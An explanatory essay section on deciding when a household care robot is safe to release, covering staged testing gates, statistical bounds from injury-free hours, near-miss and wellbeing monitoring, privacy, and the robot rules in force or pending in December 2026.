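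## Release and monitoring

Before the robot goes into anyone's home, the company has to decide whether it is ready. Much of the design still rests on guesses, such as the halved force limit for the woman's chest, and only testing can replace them with measurements. Programmers make such decisions with a deployment gate, a pass-or-fail check on each new version before customers receive it. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which proposes a gate for robots that handle objects, notes that robotics has no established equivalent. The company must therefore write its own, and it should do so before the tests begin, because after two years of work it can be tempted to count a narrow failure as a pass.

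### Five stages

| Stage | What happens | Go on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software runs in thousands of virtual homes | It keeps rules 1 to 4 in 3,000 risky scenes in a row | A later stage reveals a failure that the simulator missed |
| Laboratory | The real robot meets dummies and harmless substitutes | It passes 300 runs of each hazard in a row | It breaks one of those rules or exceeds a force limit |
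| Supervised trials | 30 informed volunteers use it for 10 hours each | No supervisor has to step in for safety | Anyone is hurt, or a supervisor steps in |
| A few homes | 20 households keep it for six months | The robot injures nobody badly enough to need treatment | It does, or near misses become more frequent |
| Wider sale | 100 homes for a year, 1,000 for a year, then 10,000 | The same, and users do no worse than similar people without a robot | Someone needs treatment, or a fault turns up that every robot shares |

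The numbers are a proposal, and another company could defend different ones. Going back means returning to the laboratory until somebody has found the cause and the robot has passed the earlier tests again.

Simulation is the cheapest way to look for failures. *ROBOGATE* concentrates its tests near the boundary between success and failure instead of spreading them evenly. For the example robot, a tester could vary how much of a walking stick a fallen towel covers to find the point where the planner starts treating the two as one pile of laundry. But a simulator includes only the dangers someone thought to model.

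The company can safely test the robot with physical objects in a laboratory. *HazardArena* (2026) used a soft mannequin as a baby, an unlit cigarette and a power strip disconnected from the mains, and a supervisor watched every run with an emergency stop within reach. It ran each condition 100 times, moving the objects by a few centimetres between runs. *LEASH* (2026) used a half-body mannequin, a silicone knife and a bowl of fake water. The company would also need a child-sized dummy on a trolley, which a tester can push out from behind a sofa at a four-year-old's running speed.

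A hazard test is more informative when paired with a safe version of the same scene. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher, so that a robot moving the lamp can drag the pitcher off the table without touching it. The paper proposes making the same request twice, with both objects in the same places, and changing only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp both times has missed the hazard, while one that refuses both times is overcautious, which a test of the hazardous scene alone would have scored as a success.

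Laboratory tests should also include deliberate faults. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking whether a robot's monitors, limits, backup controllers and brakes work together when a fault occurs. For example, a tester could disconnect a distance sensor while the robot is carrying a full basket towards the dummy.

During the supervised trials, the company must record every human intervention and its time, as *ETA* (2026) requires of researchers who report tests on real robots. If a person takes over because of a risk, the company must record a safety event and may not later reclassify it as a success. These trials give little evidence about over-trust, because volunteers may assume that the experimenters will protect them, as people in the Georgia Tech smoke experiment perhaps did.

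It seems right to choose steady adults who live without small children for the first 20 homes, since a grandchild can't consent to taking part in a trial. But the robot also needs testing on people like the woman it is for, and members of the public who discussed wellbeing robots in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) wanted extensive tests on a diverse cross-section of people. A reasonable compromise is to include several unsteady people over 80 among the 20, with a carer present whenever the robot runs during the first month. The robot would stay switched off during children's visits until the first 100 homes have had it for six months.

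The maker must also be able to reverse a release after the robot is on sale. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because a software fault made them disregard road-closure signs, according to Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026). The robot's maker needs a similar power to park every robot within an hour, which is safe for this wheeled design.

### What a clean record proves

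Suppose injuries happen at random, at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $N$ hours is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda N}$$

The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting $e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05$ gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

This bound is three divided by the number of hours, an adaptation of the rule that divides three by the number of trials. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that if the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5 percent. That is a weaker statement than a 95 percent probability that the robot is safe.

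The company needs 3 million hours without an injury to show a rate below one injury per million hours. A hundred robots working 10 hours a day, every day, run for 365,000 hours a year, so they would take about 8.2 years. If one injury happened in that time, the bound would rise from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$, and the company would need about 4.7 million hours.

Makers of self-driving cars met this problem first. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a car would have to drive 275 million miles to show that it kills fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle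 Timelines* (2025) sets a slightly stricter target, adds a safety factor of two and arrives at 844 million miles.

One injury per million hours is a sensible target for the example robot. If each robot runs for 100 hours a month, that is one injury in about 830 years for a single household, but 12 a year across 10,000 homes. The rate used to score the robot's tasks, one injury in a hundred years, or 120,000 hours, is easier to check. Doing so takes 360,000 hours without an injury, or about a year with 100 robots working 10 hours a day.

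Robots in real homes would run for fewer hours. Twenty homes at 100 hours a month supply 12,000 hours in six months, which rules out only rates above one in 4,000 hours. At that rate the woman would be hurt about every three years. The bound falls quickly as sales grow:

| Point reached | Total clean hours | Rules out more than one injury in |
|---|---|---|
| 20 homes for six months | 12,000 | 4,000 hours |
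| 100 homes for a year | 132,000 | 44,000 hours |
| 1,000 homes for a year | 1,332,000 | 444,000 hours |
| 10,000 homes for seven weeks | about 3 million | 1 million hours |

The process takes a little over two and a half years, but most of the evidence comes from paying customers. That is uncomfortable, and the best argument for it is that starting with small batches limits the harm if the robot is less safe than hoped. Suppose the true rate is one injury in 100,000 hours, ten times the target. The 100-home batch would have a 30 percent chance of a year without an injury, so the problem might go unnoticed. The 1,000-home batch would almost certainly reveal it, and if the company stops at the first injury, one person is hurt. If the company had started with 10,000 homes, there would be about ten injuries a month. The company should tell early customers that they are in an early batch and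 what it doesn't yet know.

The calculation assumes more than it seems to:

- The rate has to stay constant, but a software update can change it for every robot overnight.
- Every injury has to reach the company. If families report only half of them, 3 million clean hours support a limit of two per million.
- An hour has to carry similar risk everywhere. The example robot works mostly in empty rooms. If a person is nearby for one hour in ten, 3 million hours contain only 300,000 that test whether it hurts anyone.

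### Evidence that arrives sooner

A post in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning considers only the miles a car has driven. Engineers take many precautions when they build a vehicle, so the better question is how much the driving adds to what they could already claim about its safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* answers this with conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a partial belief held before testing and assumes the least favourable full belief that fits it.

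Here is a simple version. Before any robot enters a home, suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that it injures people less than once in 10 million hours. The least favourable assumption places the remaining 10 percent just above one in a million. After $N$ clean hours, the confidence that the rate is below one in a million is

$$\frac{0.9\,e^{-N/10^7}}{0.9\,e^{-N/10^7} + 0.1\,e^{-N/10^6}}$$

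This reaches 95 percent at about 830,000 hours, little more than a quarter of the original 3 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that strong earlier confidence can make the amount of testing feasible. A company can base the 90 percent on known failure rates of parts for the speed limit and the brakes, but for the planner it would be close to a guess. An optimistic guess would reduce testing of the planner, which needs it most.

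**Near misses** happen more often than injuries, so a company can measure their rate sooner. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a near miss, which 100 robots working 10 hours a day collect in a month. *LEASH* gives an arm that is about to hit a person the same label as one that strikes the tabletop, because judging how close each run came to damage would be subjective. A company can avoid some of that judgement by defining near misses by what sensors can measure, such as any contact above half the force limit or any stop with less than 20 cm to spare. It still won't know how many near misses correspond to one injury, and the ratio may differ between hazards, so fewer bumped shins wouldn't show that the robot has become less likely to knock her over.

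A laboratory can stage a hazard many times in a few days, even one that rarely occurs in a household. A child who visits weekly and enters the robot's room five times each visit will enter it 260 times a year. Three hundred faultless test runs with a dummy rule out only failure rates above one in a hundred, so the robot could still fail two or three times a year in that house. The rule that the robot stay still therefore needs either thousands of test runs or a backup, such as the distance sensors that stop the robot when anything comes close.

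**Stricter limits.** The company can also start with tighter restrictions than it expects to need. If the robot moves at 0.15 m/s everywhere for the first six months, a collision carries about a seventh of the energy it would at 0.4 m/s. This is the most useful of the four measures because it protects people whatever the failure rate turns out to be. But safe operation at 0.15 m/s is weak evidence of safety at 0.4 m/s, so the company should loosen one limit at a time and restart its count of operating hours after each change.

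### What to measure after release

Injury counts would miss a robot that is making the woman weaker or more credulous. The company therefore needs measures for each of the ways a well-meant robot can do harm:

| Concern | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | Injuries and near misses per 1,000 hours, and falls anywhere near the robot | Any injury that needs treatment, or a rise in near misses |
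| Over-trust | How often she checks the dispenser after a reminder, and what she thinks the robot can do | She checks less, though the robot is no more accurate |
| Deception | What she thinks it feels, records and sends to others | She thinks it worries about her, or that nobody can ever see its pictures |
| Dependence | Chair rises in 30 seconds, what she manages on its day off, and visits and phone calls per week | She declines faster than similar people without a robot |
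| Burden | Her daughter's hours, needless calls, and time to recover from a fault | More work for the daughter than before |

The last row draws on *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026), which recommends judging such systems by false alarms per day, recovery time, workload and long-term reliability. If only the daughter can restart the robot, a fault on Monday may last until she visits at the weekend.

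It is easy to measure what people believe about the robot. Somebody from the company could ask the woman and her daughter the same ten questions before delivery, after a month and after six months, including whether the robot would hold the woman up if she stumbled, whether it would notice if she were ill, and whether anyone at the company can see the room now. The company can use the wrong answers to work out what to change.

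Checking is harder to observe, since a glance at the dispenser's light leaves no record. The company could send a false reminder and see whether she notices, but that would break rule 6 and might lead her to take a second dose. A visitor can instead ask her to show what she does when the robot speaks. She will probably be more careful than usual while someone is watching, so the result is an upper limit on how carefully she usually checks.

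Changes in her strength or social life would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, which a waiting list would provide. The company could recruit 200 households for the first large batch and draw lots to decide which 100 receive robots now and which 100 receive them a year later. A trial of that size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. It would also test the original claim that she misses fewer doses with the robot than with an alarmed dispenser, provided the people on the waiting list have one.

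Customers also need to know what the monitoring finds. *Physical AI* calls for notices that name the affected ability, the action already taken and the next step, and that separate routine maintenance from urgent restrictions. The example robot might say, "My left arm has overheated. I've stopped lifting. Please ring the company," because the woman wouldn't understand a fault code.

### Monitoring against privacy

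A camera that recorded everything would measure nearly all of this, but it would be intolerable in a bedroom. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend processing data on the device, storing summaries instead of raw recordings, and showing people what is being sensed and who can see it.

The robot's daily report can list hours run, stops, contacts and the highest force. After a near miss, the robot can save 20 seconds of speed, force and distance readings. Pictures should leave the house only if the woman agrees each time. This rule slows investigation, since distance readings alone may not show whether the robot stopped for a cat or a child.

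Privacy should take priority over accuracy when counting visitors. The robot's cameras could count them accurately, but the woman would then have a machine keeping a record of her friends. Someone can instead phone each month to ask about visits and injuries. The figures will be rougher because people forget and round up. The call itself provides a little human contact, so households on the waiting list should get one too.

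Visitors to a home have not agreed to let its robot collect data about them. *Fostering Robots* (2025) proposes visitor notices, a way to opt out of recording, and a transparent complaint log for robots that collect data at home. The log deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a neighbour may report a problem that no sensor was designed to detect.

The company may reasonably require the early households to share injury reports, as long as it tells them before they pay. Later customers should be able to refuse, and the company must leave the hours of those who do out of $N$. Otherwise their homes would count as injury-free even if someone had been hurt.

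### The rules in December 2026

Which law or standard applies depends mostly on where the robot works. The draft standard for robots that balance, ISO 25785-1, doesn't cover the example robot. ISO lists it as a committee draft for industrial workplaces where the public is excluded or restricted, and refers makers of household robots to other standards such as ISO 13482. The example robot would also fall outside it because it stays upright without power. ZDNet Korea reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028. DIN, the German standards body, also lists it as a planned European standard.

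A legged home robot such as NEO is in a worse position. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* noted in 2025 that no current standard fully addresses the risks of balancing, and the one now in preparation covers only factory use.

ISO 13482 is the standard that fits the example robot, as a mobile servant. Its revision was still awaiting final approval in September 2026. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the revision identifies the right hazards but includes no binding criteria or test methods for those that arise between a person and a robot. A robot changes what people do, which in turn changes what the robot perceives. Lee also objects that older adults, often the intended users, have no systematic place in the groups writing the standard. According to the magazine, the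 update also sets no limits and has no means of enforcement.

Laws and contracts usually enforce standards, so the complaint about enforcement is partly misplaced. The lack of test methods matters more, because two laboratories could follow the same standard, test for over-trust in different ways and reach opposite verdicts. Lee also thinks that limiting the conditions a home robot works in, as factories do, makes it less useful. That is true of the example robot, which does little while anyone is in the room, but its risks are simple enough to calculate only because of those limits.

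In Europe, the Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that examined five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. The company must therefore comply with the law without a finished standard for showing that it has done so.

The EU also postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 or August 2028. Whether they apply to this robot may depend on whether its AI counts as a safety component. It might not, because the design keeps the speed limit and the stop independent of the AI. The revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers strictly liable for defective software as well as hardware, applies sooner. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

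China is moving fastest, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes an advised top speed of 0.5 m/s near people and success rates of 90 percent for grasping rigid objects and 85 percent for soft or fragile ones. A common simulation platform will let testers compare different makers' robots in the same scenes. E Lei, who worked on the movement section, calls the figures a minimum standard.

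Not all of the standards' recommendations suit a home. The example robot is already limited to 0.4 m/s near the woman, and dropping three towels in 20 is merely annoying. But the standards also advise that robots be able to move 15 kg loads, an ability this robot doesn't need and that would make its arms more dangerous.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to reach that number by 2028. Besides the nine mandatory standards proposed in December, another draft would give every robot a product identity code. IT之家 reports that more than 28,000 humanoids had codes under an earlier scheme by May.

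Mondaq's *Humanoid Robots In The Home* explains that the United States has no coherent framework for humanoids in homes, so injured people rely on state product liability law. They can claim that the robot's design was defective, or that the maker built it badly or failed to warn them. A design claim becomes difficult if the robot's software keeps learning after the sale, because the parties must first agree on what the design was. A failure-to-warn claim is simpler because it doesn't require proof of bad engineering. If the woman pulled a robot over on herself, a court might ask whether the maker had told her that the robot's arm wouldn't hold her.

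| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Covers the example robot? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft, publication expected in 2028 | No |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current, revision near approval | Yes, though compliance is voluntary unless a law or buyer requires it |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Yes, if sold in the EU |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Many postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Perhaps |
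| EU Product Liability Directive | National laws due by 9 December 2026 | Yes, after an injury |
| China's first six standards | Apply from 1 April 2027 | Probably, if sold in China |
| US state liability law | In force | Yes, after an injury |

Liability can cost manufacturers enough to change their behaviour. Legal 500 cites a $329 million verdict that a Miami jury returned in August 2025 after a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. But liability works best for sudden injuries with an obvious cause. A woman whose legs weakened over two years, or whose friends gradually stopped phoning, would struggle to prove that the robot was responsible.

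It may also discourage monitoring, because a lawyer can use a company's log of near misses against it in court. A company that kept no log would have trouble explaining why, but a start-up short of money may not worry about that yet. Promising in the sales contract to publish near-miss counts every three months would make it harder for a company to stop counting when the numbers get worse.
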